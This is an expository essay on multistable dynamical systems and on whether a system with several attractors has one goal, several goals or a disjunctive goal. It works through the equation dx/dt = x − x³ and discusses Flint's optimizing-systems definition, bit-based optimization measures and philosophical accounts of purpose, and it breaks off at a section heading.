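# Systems with several stable states, and which of those states counts as the goal

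## Attractors, basins and systems with more than one stable state

A multistable system can settle into any of several stable states under the same external conditions. Which state it reaches depends on where it started and what disturbed it along the way. Magnets, lakes, genetic switches, computer memories and trained neural networks all behave this way. The subject belongs to dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time under a fixed rule. It also bears on an older question about purpose. People often say that a system has a goal when it reliably moves to one state and returns there after a disturbance, as a heated room returns to the temperature set on its thermostat. The goal is harder to name when the system has more than one such state.

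An ordinary light switch has two stable states, on and off. If you press the lever partway and let go, a spring pushes it back, but once the lever passes the middle, the same spring pushes it to the other side. A ball in a landscape with two valleys separated by a hill behaves similarly. Friction brings it to rest at the bottom of one valley, and it rolls back there after a nudge unless the nudge is hard enough to take it over the hill.

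### The vocabulary

The *state space* of a system is the set of all conditions it can be in. For the light switch, this is roughly the range of angles of the lever. The state of a rolling ball includes both its position and its velocity, since a ball halfway up a slope may be moving up or down. Its state space is therefore a plane. As a system changes, its state follows a path through the state space, called a *trajectory*. Sommerer points out in *The End of Classical Determinism* that trajectories of such a system never cross, because a crossing would give one starting condition two possible futures. The starting state therefore determines where the system ends up, as long as nothing interferes.

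An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, that the system moves to from every nearby start and then stays in. Its *basin of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which the system ends up there, much as a lake's catchment area is all the land whose rain drains into it. The *basin boundary* separates two basins, and a small push there decides which attractor the system reaches. A system with two or more attractors under the same external conditions is *multistable*, and one with exactly two is *bistable*.

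*The Basins Zoo* (Wagemakers, 2025) collects dozens of multistable systems, including lasers, competing species and a model of the British power grid. Its definition adds the practical requirement that some criterion can distinguish the outcomes, so two resting points too close together for a computer to separate do not count as two. Wagemakers's first example is a coin toss, which looks random, although in a deterministic description the outcome is fixed when the coin leaves the hand. He also notes that people made coins, dice and roulette wheels to have several outcomes, whereas in other systems the extra stable states are unplanned side effects. This difference matters when discussing a system's goals.

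The term "attractor" only describes where typical trajectories go in the long run, and the mathematician John Milnor warns in *Attractor* (2006) against reading it as a pull from a distance. A ball on a hillside responds to the slope under it at that moment, and the valley floor has no effect on it until it gets there. Friction is essential for the ball to settle. A ball that lost no energy would roll back and forth forever, and according to MathWorld's *Attractor*, conservative systems, in which nothing dissipates, have no attractors.

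### One equation in full

The simplest bistable system needs only one number, x, to describe its state. The state space is the number line, and the rule is

dx/dt = x − x³.

The left side is the rate at which x changes, so x rises when this rate is positive and falls when it is negative. The system rests where the rate is zero. Since x − x³ = x(1 − x)(1 + x), this happens only at −1, 0 and +1.

| Start at x | Speed dx/dt | Direction | Ends at |
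|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +6 | rising | −1 |
| −0.5 | −0.375 | falling | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| +0.5 | +0.375 | rising | +1 |
| +2 | −6 | falling | +1 |

A system displaced slightly from +1 or −1 moves back, while a system displaced slightly from 0 moves further away. Rothman (2022), in the MIT course notes *Lecture notes for 12.006J/18.353J/2.050J, Nonlinear Dynamics*, gives a general test for stability. If f(x) is the right side of the equation and η is a small distance from a rest point x*, then dη/dt is approximately f′(x*) times η, where f′ is the slope of f. The distance shrinks exponentially if the slope is negative, so the point is stable, and grows exponentially if the slope is positive, so the point is unstable. Here f′(x) = 1 − 3x². The slope is −2 at both −1 and +1, which makes them stable, and +1 at 0, so a small displacement there grows by a factor of about 2.7 in every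 unit of time.

That leaves two attractors. The basin of +1 is every positive number and the basin of −1 every negative number, with the single point 0 as the boundary. The sign of the start decides the end, and the exact solution confirms it. From a starting value x₀ other than zero,

x(t) = ± 1 / √(1 + (1/x₀² − 1)e^(−2t)),

with the sign of x₀ in front. The exponential term dies away, the square root tends to 1, and x tends to +1 or −1 without ever changing sign. The size of x₀ affects only how long this takes. A start at 0.1 reaches 0.9 after about 3.0 units of time, and a start at 0.001 needs about 7.6. A system that begins very near the boundary lingers there, and for a while an observer could not easily tell which way it will go.

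Rothman treats the equation as one member of a family, dx/dt = rx − x³, in which r stands for some outside condition. The table shows the case where r is fixed at 1. When r is negative, 0 is the only rest point and it is stable, so the system ends up there wherever it starts. When r is positive, 0 becomes unstable and two stable points appear, at plus and minus the square root of r. One of his examples is an upright beam that buckles to the left or right when the weight on top is heavy enough. So whether a system has one stable state or two can depend on outside conditions.

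The landscape with two valleys is another picture of the same equation. Define a height, or *potential*, V(x), such that the speed is always the downhill slope: dx/dt = −dV/dx. For this system

V = x⁴/4 − x²/2.

The curve has a hump at x = 0, where V = 0, and two valley floors at x = −1 and x = +1, where V = −1/4. It is a standard example of a "double well" in Steven Strogatz's textbook on nonlinear dynamics. FOSSEE, an Indian project for free educational software, offers code for the textbook that draws the curve. Along any trajectory V changes at the rate −(dV/dx)², which is never positive, so the system only moves downhill and stops where the curve is level. Rothman adds that the motion is "without inertia". The system moves like a ball in thick syrup, which creeps downhill and stops at the bottom without coasting up the far side.

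### Disturbances, and the trouble with boundaries

Suppose the system sits at +1 and something pushes it to 0.3. It is still in the basin of +1, so it climbs back to +1. If the push instead takes it to −0.1, it slides down to −1, although this push, of length 1.1, is less than twice as long as the first, of length 0.7. The system stays at −1 after the push ends, and only another push back across the boundary can return it to +1. A single push from +1 changes the outcome only if it is to the left and longer than 1. Two pushes of 0.6 to the left have no lasting effect if the system recovers in between, but in quick succession they carry it to −0.2, which is in the basin of −1. *Basin stability* is the probability that a random disturbance leaves the system at a given attractor. *Hysteresis* is the dependence of a state on past conditions as well as present ones.

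In this example each basin is a simple block, and every starting point leads to the nearest attractor. Neither holds in general, and a little inertia is enough to make both false. Sommerer studies a particle with momentum and slight friction in the potential (1 − x²)², which has the shape of V above, stretched fourfold and shifted upward. A particle released at rest a little to the right of the hump ends in the right valley. If it is released further to the right, it starts higher and has enough energy to cross the hump once, so it ends in the left valley. From further out still, it crosses twice and ends on the right again. The starting positions therefore fall into alternating intervals, and in the full plane of positions and velocities the basins become curved bands. The boundary between them is itself a trajectory that ends exactly on top of the hump, and the chance of seeing it in an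 experiment with a random start is zero.

Oldham and Weigert (2016), in *Friction Causing Unpredictability*, reduce the idea to a particle in a box with a thin barrier in the middle. In one of their models, the particle loses a fixed share of its momentum each time it bounces off a wall, until it can no longer pass the barrier. If it keeps 99% at each bounce and sets off to the right with 1.20 times the momentum it needs to pass, their formula gives 19 bounces, and it ends in the right half. With 1.19 times the momentum, it bounces 18 times and ends in the left half. The starting momenta that lead to each half form alternating bands. Weaker friction makes these bands narrower, so it is harder to predict where the particle will end up, even though nothing in the model is random or chaotic.

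Some boundaries are more complicated than stripes. McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) distinguish smooth boundaries from fractal ones, which show fresh detail at every magnification, and they expect fractal boundaries to be common in typical systems. With a smooth boundary, measuring the starting state ten times more accurately makes the share of starts whose outcome is in doubt ten times smaller. Fractal boundaries reduce the benefit of better measurement. One system in Wagemakers's catalogue has two stable points in a two-dimensional state space and a boundary of fractal dimension 1.8. Its share of doubtful starts shrinks only as the 0.2th power of the measurement error, so making that share ten times smaller requires a measurement a hundred thousand times more accurate. This limits what an observer can know about the outcome, but each start off the boundary still leads to only one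 attractor.

### What counts as one attractor

An attractor can be a cycle or a more complicated set as well as a point. The beat of a resting heart and the swing of a pendulum clock are attracting cycles, since their rhythm returns after a moderate disturbance. Milnor gives an example in the plane in which every trajectory except the one that starts at the centre winds onto a circle of radius 1. The distance r from the centre obeys the familiar equation dr/dt = r − r³, while the angle changes at a constant rate. Strange attractors are more complicated. In the one that Edward Lorenz found in a simplified model of the atmosphere, neighbouring trajectories drift apart but all remain within the same bounded set. Stable points are enough for most of the cases that involve a choice between several goals, and a cycle or strange attractor can usually replace a point without changing the argument.

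Whether −1 and +1 count as two attractors or one depends on the definition. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, found no agreement on the most useful definition and proposed his own, with two conditions. A random start must have a positive chance of ending in the set, and no smaller closed set within it may attract the same starting points, apart from exceptions of probability zero. The points −1 and +1 each meet both conditions. The interval from −1 to +1 fails the second, because its two endpoints alone attract every start except 0. The pair {−1, +1} meets both, because dropping either point would lose the starts on half of the line. Milnor states that any finite union of attractors is also an attractor. He calls an attractor that contains no smaller one a *minimal attractor*, and this system has two.

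Other definitions include that restriction. MathWorld requires that an attractor not be divisible into several attractors with distinct basins, and Milnor's later article also reserves the word for sets that do not split. The narrower usage is convenient because it lets one count attractors, and the equation then has exactly two. This does not imply that a goal must also be indivisible. "End at −1 or at +1" correctly describes what the system does from almost every start.

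A system that obeys dx/dt = x − x³ and starts at 0.3 climbs to +1 and returns there after every modest push. Someone who watched only this run would probably call +1 its goal. If the system starts at −0.3, it falls to −1 and returns there in the same way. Replacing x by −x leaves the equation unchanged, so the rule itself doesn't single out either state. We know every trajectory and both basins, but is the system's goal +1, −1, or whichever of the two belongs to the basin it is in? Is its goal to reach either one? Or does it have no goal?

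## One goal, several goals, or "one or the other"

Deciding whether the goal is +1, −1 or "either" requires a definition of what it means for a system to tend towards something. Alex Flint (2020) gives one in *The ground of optimization*, using terms close to those of attractors and basins. He defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to evolve "towards one of a set of configurations" from any start in a larger set, and keeps tending towards the same target set even if disturbed on the way. The essay started a long discussion among AI safety researchers, partly about how large the target set may be.

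### Flint's definition, part by part

Flint treats everything involved as one physical system. For a team building a house, he imagines the builders, their food, the materials and the blueprint together in a sealed chamber. He does not look for a separate part that does the optimizing, because often there is none. A configuration is a state of the whole system. The *target set* contains the states that the system tends towards, which in this example are those where a house matching the blueprint stands. The basin contains every configuration with able-bodied builders and usable materials. If someone takes out a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day. Flint defines the basin for the target set as a whole, so if a target set contains two attractors, his basin combines both of their basins.

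Each part of the definition excludes something. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the water has to start there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. A satellite nudged into a new orbit has no tendency to return to its old one. Billiard balls come to rest, but in different positions if someone moves one while they are rolling. Flint concludes that a billiard table has no set of configurations towards which it evolves despite disturbances.

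Flint intends the words "one of a set" to include systems with several end states. His examples include a tree and a ball in a valley with several low points. If you cut off some of the tree's branches, its final shape will probably be different, but it will still grow towards one of its possible full-grown shapes. There are a great many such shapes, though they are a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange the atoms in a sealed region 100 metres on each side. For Flint, a disturbance that changes *which* end state the system reaches is not in itself a failure.

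Flint's first example has two end states, although it is supposed to have one. A short program finds the square root of two by starting with a guess x and repeatedly moving it downhill on the function (x² − 2)², which has two minima, at +√2 and −√2. Flint says that you can overwrite the guess with any number while the program runs and it will still arrive at the square root of two. But if you overwrite it with −0.5, the program ends at −1.414, and if you overwrite it with exactly 0, the program stops there because the slope is zero. With the step size in Flint's code, a guess of 20 overshoots to about −11.8 in one step and ends at the negative root, while a guess above about 22.4 grows until the program fails. The answer −1.414 is wrong for someone who asked for the square root of two, which by convention means the positive root, but correct for someone who asked for a number whose square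 is two.

### Three readings of the same system

The equation dx/dt = x − x³, with attractors A at −1 and B at +1, allows the same choice. Each reading of the system's goal is a choice of target set and basin.

| Reading | Target set and basin | A push takes the system from +1 to −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-goal (B) | {B}, with the positive numbers | The system fails |
| Several-goals | {B}, with the positive numbers; {A}, with the negative numbers | The system's goal changes from B to A |
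| Disjunctive | {A, B}, with every number except 0 | The system still reaches its goal |

The system follows the same trajectory under all three readings, including the slide to −1, but each reading describes the result differently. If B is the one goal, Flint's term fits: he writes that an optimizing system "dies" when something carries it out of its basin. On the several-goals reading, the system has lost one goal and acquired another. On the disjunctive reading, either state counts as the goal, so nothing much has happened, just as nothing is wrong with a tree of unusual shape.

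Different goals produce different behaviour once something besides the slope acts on the system. Flint adds a robot to his valley to get the ball to the bottom, lifting it over a barrier if necessary. Suppose such a robot works in a landscape with two valleys, A on the left and B on the right, and the ball is lying in A. A robot with goal B carries the ball over the hill to B. A robot that accepts either valley leaves it in A, though it would fetch the ball down if it got stuck on the hilltop. Because the robot with goal B removes the ball from A, the floor of A is no longer an attractor of the combined system, and only one stable state is left. A ball with no robot doesn't cross the hill, and its behaviour gives no reason to prefer B to A as the goal.

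Flint grades optimizing systems by *robustness*, the variety and size of the disturbances they can withstand. A self-driving car can cope with being moved elsewhere on the road, but perhaps not with a change to a few critical bits in its computer. A system's robustness also depends on which states count as the goal. If B is the only goal, the system at +1 fails when pushed more than 1 to the left, but if the goal is "A or B", it withstands any push that does not land it exactly on 0.

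He also asks whether a system is *retargetable*, meaning that a microscopic change can give it a different target set while leaving it just as good at optimizing. A robot that moves a vase to a certain spot is retargetable, because changing a few of its memory cells will make it move the vase somewhere else. A ball in a valley is not retargetable. A tree is in between, because giving it leaves of a different shape would require changing the genes in all of its cells.

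Retargetable machines are also multistable if their memory is included in the state. A robot is then in one basin when set to put the vase on the table and in another when set to put it on the shelf, and Flint describes such changes of memory as a way to "navigate between convergence basins". It is natural to say that this system has several goals, rather than the single goal "table or shelf", because a stored value selects the end state and stays fixed while the vase and the obstacles move. A young tree holds no such record of where its branches will finally be, so "any full-grown shape" describes its goal better. In dx/dt = x − x³, the sign of x selects the end state and never changes without a push, while the size of x shows how far the system still has to go. This favours the several-goals reading, although the sign of x is a very limited kind of memory.

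### What the word "or" costs

A larger target is easier to hit, so "A or B" ought to earn a system less credit than "B". Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes ranking all possible outcomes by preference, counting those at least as good as the one that occurred, and dividing by the total. The result is the chance of doing at least as well by picking an outcome at random. Optimization power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one over this chance, so each extra bit means a target half as large. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits because two of the eight are at least as good. When the outcomes form a continuum, a measure replaces the count.

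Let x range from −2 to 2, with all starts in this range equally likely, and count an attractor as reached when x is within 0.1 of it. The target B then runs from 0.9 to 1.1. It covers 0.2 of the range's length of 4, or 5%, which corresponds to log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits. The target "A or B" covers 10%, which corresponds to 3.3 bits. The system reaches B from half of the starts and "A or B" from nearly all of them. Accepting either attractor therefore doubles the success rate but makes the target one bit less specific.

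That bit comes from the system having started on the right. Among the starts on that side, from 0 to 2, the target B fills 10%, which is again 3.3 bits. The dynamics therefore narrow the possibilities by a factor of ten on either side of the boundary. The further factor of two in B's score should be credited to whoever or whatever put the system on the right.

If states closer to B rank higher, a run that misses B and ends at −1 still scores 0.4 bits, because three quarters of the range is at least as close to B as −1 is. Over all starts, the goal B averages about 2.4 bits per run and the goal "A or B" averages 3.3. A designer who can choose the starting side would do better to specify B, but for someone who can't, "A or B" more accurately describes what the system achieves.

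The totals themselves mean little. With a tolerance of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the two scores become 7.6 and 6.6 bits. Several readers of Flint's essay raised similar complaints about his definition, which requires a "small" target set, or merely one smaller than the basin, without specifying a size. One asked whether a target set that leaves out a single state would qualify. Another pointed out that adding dummy variables that always return to zero can make a system look as powerful as one likes. Here, adding a variable y that decays to 0, with the same range and tolerance as x, raises both scores by 4.3 bits. Neither change affects the one-bit gap, so the comparison between the readings is more reliable than either score.

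In the discussion, Flint suggested measuring the degree of optimization by the size of the target set relative to its basin. This ratio is 10% for A alone, for B alone (0.2 out of 2), and for "A or B" (0.4 out of 4), so it can't be used to decide which reading is right.

### When every end state counts as success

One can abuse the disjunctive reading by putting every attractor of a system into its target set. Every system that settles then counts as having reached its goal, wherever it ends up. The wiki page *Defining optimization*, by researchers who are looking for a formal definition and say that none is generally accepted yet, mentions an even simpler trick, which is to declare after any run that the system was aiming for that exact outcome.

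Flint's definition has trouble excluding his billiard table, because the result depends on which variables make up the table's state. A table with friction evolves towards the set of configurations in which all balls are at rest, whatever their initial motion, and still does so after someone has moved one of them. If the state includes the balls' velocities, this target set is a vanishingly small part of all possible states, and the table qualifies. Flint is right to exclude it only if the state consists of positions alone. The balls can stop almost anywhere, so the target set then fills nearly the whole space, as with the bottle cap.

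Measuring in bits reduces the problem. Suppose the range from −2 to 2 contains more and more evenly spaced attractors, each with a band of width 0.2, and all of them belong to the target set.

| Attractors in the target set | Share of the range | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.3 |
| 2 | 10% | 3.3 |
| 5 | 25% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 20 | 100% | 0 |

A goal of reaching any one of n equal attractors gives log₂ n fewer bits of information about where the system will end up than a goal that names one of them. If each attractor covers 5% of the range of x, a goal that accepts any of twenty attractors rules out nothing, while one that accepts either of two still rules out 90% of the range. A disjunctive goal therefore becomes trivial gradually as attractors are added, and in a bistable system it is far from trivial. These figures don't prevent anyone from choosing the target after seeing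 the outcome, which requires a different remedy.

Vanessa Kosoy raised broader objections in a review of the essay. She considers the clause about disturbances redundant, because a system that stays inside its basin will keep its tendency anyway. Without that clause, she argues, the definition roughly describes an attractor in dynamical systems theory. She would replace the target set with a utility function, which assigns a degree of goodness to every state. A utility function can rank B best and A second best, which none of the three readings can do. But the equation does not supply the degrees. Its two valleys are equally deep, and even if they were not, a valley's depth depends on slopes and need not match anyone's preferences. Flint was wary of a similar proposal in the discussion, because for any system one can invent some ordering of states that it climbs.

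Kosoy also requires an agent to learn, meaning that it can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which of them it is in. This would help a good deal in deciding which states count as the goal. A ball in an unfamiliar landscape just rolls down the nearest slope, but a system that has learned to seek B will look for B there too, and its behaviour can show whether A would have satisfied it.

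### What ten runs can tell

Often nobody knows the equation and only observations are available. Suppose someone watches ten runs of a bistable system. Five start on the left and end at A, and five start on the right and end at B. One can ask how probable these results are under different hypotheses about the goal.

- "The goal is A, and the system goes wrong 10% of the time" gives each run to A a probability of 0.9 and each run to B a probability of 0.1. The product is 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵, or 5.9 × 10⁻⁶.
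- "The goal is A or B, at even odds" gives 0.5¹⁰, or 9.8 × 10⁻⁴.
- "The goal is A from the left and B from the right, with 10% error" gives 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35.

The hypothesis that mentions the starting side does about 360 times better than even odds, an advantage of 8.5 bits. It is also longer, and a long enough hypothesis can fit anything. Yudkowsky addresses this with a principle called Minimum Message Length, under which stating a system's goal must shorten the description of its behavior by more than the length of the statement. This also guards against choosing targets after the fact, because stating an exact outcome as the goal takes as many bits as reporting the outcome.

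The conditional hypothesis therefore wins unless it takes more than 8.5 extra bits to state. Suppose the observer had noted 64 circumstances of each run, such as the temperature, the hour and the starting side. Picking out one of the 64 takes 6 bits, and specifying which attractor goes with each of its two values takes 2 more, so the conditional hypothesis wins by half a bit. With 100 circumstances it would lose by a fraction of a bit and need one more run to win, since each further run of the same kind adds 0.85 bits in its favour. If the observer had not recorded where the runs began, even odds would be the best of the three hypotheses. If all ten runs had started on the right, the simple hypothesis "the goal is B" would have been enough.

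*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this sort of calculation into a general method. It compares describing a system as a "device", which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, with describing it as an "agent", which picks actions that serve some goal, with occasional errors. Each description starts with a probability of one half, which is then updated on the observed behaviour. The method averages over all possible error rates instead of assuming one, such as 10%. Applied to the ten runs, the formula gives the conditional hypothesis a probability of 1/11 and "the goal is A" a probability of 1/2772. The lead over even odds shrinks to 6.5 bits, so an observer with 64 circumstances to choose from would need twelve runs instead of ten.

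In their experiments, a triangle moves through a small grid world with walls and four coloured balloons. They score each description by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed path, so lower is better. When the triangle runs in circles, the device description scores 18.0 and the agent description 37.5. When it goes straight to a balloon, the agent description scores 11.3 and the device description 18.2. In the case closest to multistability, the triangle sets off for one balloon and turns towards another before it arrives. Describing it as an agent with one fixed goal scores 92.1, far worse than the device description at 64.5. But if the model lets the agent change its goal now and then, with a probability that falls as the run goes on, the score drops to 30.3. A path that seems aimless can therefore be described as purposeful if the agent may pursue several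 goals in turn. Each switch adds to the score, so allowing switches would not improve the score of a system that changed direction at every step. In a bistable system, the switches would also be predictable, since they happen when the state crosses the basin boundary, and a model that used this fact would add less to the score for each one.

### Narrow goals that look like wide ones

An experiment by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, suggests that an agent's behaviour often would not show that it has a disjunctive goal. They call behaviour goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that one can predict it by assuming that it serves that function. Their first example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the left or the right end. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, which is one bit in natural-logarithm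 units. One that goes there 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. If there were cheese at both ends, every move would satisfy the goal "cheese at either end", so by their definition even a perfectly consistent mouse would score 0 for it. This disjunction is trivial in the same way as the one for the row of twenty attractors, and gives the same result.

MacDermott and colleagues tested an agent that crosses a grid of 4 by 10 squares, along a cliff and in gusty wind, to reach a goal square in the far corner. They widened the goal to two, three and four squares along each of the two edges that meet in that corner, and computed the best behaviour for each width. As the goal widened, the behaviour scored lower for goal-directedness towards it, because more ways of acting would have done well. They also had a program search for the utility function that best explained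 the behaviour, and the score for that function stayed high. The agent heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares explains its path better than the true one. Its behaviour therefore looks like the pursuit of a few particular squares, even though any goal square would have counted as success.

The ten runs have the same weakness. "A from the left, B from the right" describes the two basins, and all three readings can produce it. The system could have two goals, one for each basin. Its goal could be to reach either attractor, in which case it goes to the nearer one. Or its only goal could be B, if it has no means of crossing the hill from the left. "The goal is A, with 10% error" did badly because it spread the failures over all the runs, when they occurred in every run from one side and none from the other. If "cannot cross from the right" replaces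 the random error, the single-goal hypothesis fits as well as the others.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think the difficulty is general. A system directed at one goal is hard to distinguish from a system directed at a more detailed version of that goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want this particular piece, or any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Several attributions can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, and that any such measure shows only how well a model fits a system. Their argument applies directly to bistable systems, because "B" is a more detailed version of the goal "A or B".

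They are right about passive observation of a few runs, but one can test their own question of whether the mouse would run after a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one. MacDermott and colleagues also expect a true goal to keep predicting behaviour after the circumstances change, whereas a spurious one happens to fit a particular set of circumstances. Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that first measures what an agent can do and then how far it uses this ability for a given task. This makes it possible to tell whether an agent doesn't want to cross the hill or isn't able to.

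Two changes to the bistable system would be enough to distinguish three possible goals: "B", "A or B", and "A" while the system is on the left. The first is to add a way across the hill that the system can use with almost no effort. A system whose only goal is B will then leave the left valley, while the other two will stay. The second change, which separates those two, is to start the system on the left and put a wall in front of A. The system will cross over to B if its goal is "A or B", but will keep trying to get past the wall if its goal on the left is A. A ball doesn't cross over in either experiment and comes to rest against the wall. This counts against "B" and "A or B", unless one adds that a ball can't use a crossing. The ball might have the goal A while it is on the left, or it might have no goal at all.

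## What philosophers of purpose say about several possible end states

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a marble in a bowl has a goal. Many of them wanted to explain purpose in animals and machines without assuming that every purposeful thing has a mind, or that a future state can cause a present one. They proposed defining a goal by how a system behaves, and critics replied that the marble behaves much like a purposeful system. Most of their examples have a single end state, but the arguments also apply to systems with two.

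### Feedback, plasticity and persistence

An early attempt came from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship is purposeful in this sense, but a clock is not, because its movement has no final condition. They also count a roulette wheel as purposeless, although its ball always settles in a pocket, so they evidently did not regard landing in some pocket or other as the wheel's goal.

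In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call purposeful behaviour *teleological* when it is controlled by the remaining error, which is the difference between the present state and the final one. Feedback is negative when it makes the object reduce this error. A frog that snaps at a fly moves too fast to correct its aim on the way, so they class its strike as purposeful but without feedback.

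They also require the object to supply its own energy, which excludes a ball that rolls back after a push. So imagine a motorised cart on a straight track that measures its position x and drives itself at the speed x − x³, with attractors A at −1 and B at +1 as before. If B is the goal, the error is x − 1, and the equation becomes

dx/dt = −x(x + 1) · (x − 1).

The factor x(x + 1) is positive for every x above 0, so on that side the cart always reduces its error. With A as the goal, the error is x + 1, and the same step gives

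dx/dt = −x(x − 1) · (x + 1).

Here the factor x(x − 1) is positive for every x below 0. By the feedback test, each attractor is therefore a goal within its own basin. The test can also mislead, because a cart that starts at −2 and drives to A reduces its distance from B from 3 to nearly 2. Its whole run therefore shows negative feedback with reference to B, even though it never reaches B.

Later writers looked for a definition that did not depend on one mechanism. *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* (1976) lists Braithwaite, Nagel and Sommerhoff among those who tried to replace the vocabulary of goals with other terms. They had good reason to look beyond feedback. If the kidneys fail to remove excess water, sweating may do it instead, and Garson notes in *Function and Teleology* that no single feedback loop clearly regulates both responses.

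Ernest Nagel's account of goal-directed behaviour became the standard one. Bedau sets out its two tests in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Behaviour shows *plasticity* with respect to a state if the system can reach that state by different routes or from different starting points. It shows *persistence* if, within limits, the system adjusts when something would otherwise keep it from the state. Nagel's main example is the water content of mammalian blood, which stays near 90%. When it rises, the kidneys remove water faster, and when it falls, the muscles release more water.

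| Proposed goal | Plasticity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| B | The cart reaches +1 from 0.5 and from 2 | It returns to +1 after a push to 0.3 |
| A | The cart reaches −1 from −0.5 and from −2 | It returns to −1 after a push to −0.3 |
| A or B | The cart reaches one of them from every start except 0 | It settles again after any push that does not land on 0 |

All three proposals pass Nagel's tests, because the phrase "within limits" allows the limits to lie at the basin boundary. If the tests required recovery from larger pushes, only the pair would pass, as with Flint's robustness. But they set no particular limit, so they can't be used to tell whether a system has several goals or one disjunctive goal. Garson accepts that any system may have several goals on this approach.

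### Missing goals and multiple goals

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler published an influential criticism of such definitions, "Thoughts on Teleology". It raises the difficulties of missing goals and multiple goals. A cat crouching in front of a mousehole illustrates both.

Suppose a cat is waiting for a mouse that has already left. No mouse sends it any signals, and waiting will never bring it into the right relation to one. A definition of a goal that requires a real final condition therefore implies that the cat has no goal. Garson calls this the problem of goal-failure.

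Braithwaite measured the plasticity of a piece of behaviour by the range of surrounding conditions under which it leads to the goal. By this measure, the same behaviour can have several goals. The cat's waiting leads to a mouse under many conditions. It also leads to a bowl of cream under many conditions, because the owner may bring one at various times and for various reasons. The waiting is then plastic with respect to cream as well, although the cat isn't waiting for cream.

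The cart has the same problem. When it is at 0.5 and moving towards B, a push to the left shorter than 0.5 still lets it reach B, and a longer push sends it to A. A range of conditions leads to each outcome, so by Braithwaite's measure the cart has both goals at once. Even a cart at rest at B would have A as a goal, since any push to the left longer than 1 sends it there.

Persistence provides a reply, because the cart at 0.5 corrects for small pushes that would keep it from B but not for being on course to miss A. Its goal is then B alone until something carries it across the boundary, as the several-goals reading implies. The reply works less well when two outcomes always occur together. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) discusses Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day. This keeps the light around them roughly constant, and Wright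 believed that it also steadied their oxygen supply. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be something like avoiding predators. Because the plankton follow the light, experiments with artificial light can separate these outcomes, as the crossing and the wall did for the two valleys.

Garson reports that Manier and Adams respond to the problem of the missing mouse by holding that a feedback system is goal-directed because an internal representation of the goal governs it, whether or not the system reaches that goal. A cat can represent a mouse that has left, and it can represent a mouse without representing cream. But anyone who accepts this has to explain, without assuming a purpose, what makes a state of the cat's brain a representation of a mouse, and that is hard for a closely related reason.

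### The marble in the bowl

Bedau presses a simpler objection, which doesn't depend on there being more than one candidate for the goal. It has three premises.

1. If plasticity and persistence are enough for a goal, then any system that shows both with respect to some state is goal-directed.
2. A marble in a bowl shows both with respect to resting at the bottom. It gets there from many starting points, and it rolls back after a push.
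3. A marble in a bowl has no goal.

Plasticity and persistence are therefore not enough for a system to have a purpose. Bedau calls the search for the missing condition the *equilibrium problem*. The argument still holds if the bowl has a second hollow, because a marble with two stable resting places has no more purpose than a marble with one. This is why the argument is the main support for the no-goal reading.

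One could reject the third premise and say that the marble does have a goal. Nagel was unwilling to do this because nearly every process would then be goal-directed, and the term would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds that a malfunctioning system would be directed to the wrong goal. Suppose a thermostat set to 20 degrees has a bent part and holds the room at 25. It corrects every departure from 25, so by Nagel's tests 25 degrees is its goal and it is working perfectly. Likewise, if a builder meant a bistable device to rest at B but it has fallen to A, it passes the tests with respect to A. A defender of the single-goal reading therefore needs some basis other than the device's motion for calling A a failure.

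Another response is that a system has a goal only if somebody takes an interest in its end state. Bedau objects that there would then have been no goals before people existed, and that undiscovered species would have none now. Caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl also doesn't give the marble a goal.

Nagel himself tried to exclude systems as simple as the marble by adding a condition of independence, which requires that the value of one variable at a given moment be compatible with any values of the others. It isn't clear which variables he had in mind, so Bedau tries several versions of the condition, along with a related one about complexity.

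| Added condition | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, since temperature changes its length. So does one hanging from a balloon, since its altitude affects gravity |
| At least two independent restoring forces act | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet passes, since gravity and magnetism both pull it back |
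| The independent restoring forces work in coordination | The kidneys and muscles fail, since each responds only to the blood |
| Disturbing forces are independent of restoring forces | Most genuine goal-directed systems fail, since their corrections match the disturbances |
| Apart from the balance that the system itself brings about, the two kinds of force are independent | The marble passes, since shattering the bowl destroys the balance |
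| The causal link between disturbance and correction is not simple and direct | A sufficiently elaborate pendulum passes |

The pendulum that meets the last condition hangs from a balloon, has another pendulum attached to it, and changes length with the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. Bedau concludes that more complexity would not make the marble purposeful. Extra attractors wouldn't make a system purposeful either. A pendulum with a steel bob and two strong magnets beneath it, one to the left and one to the right, can come to rest over either magnet, but it is hardly more purposeful than a pendulum with one resting place.

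The weak point is the third premise, which rests on common sense. Someone who thinks goal-directedness comes in degrees, much as Flint grades optimizing systems by robustness, can accept that the marble has a very small amount of it without weakening their view much. They still have to explain the bent thermostat, because grading how well a system holds its temperature doesn't show that the temperature is wrong.

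### What a stable state is good for

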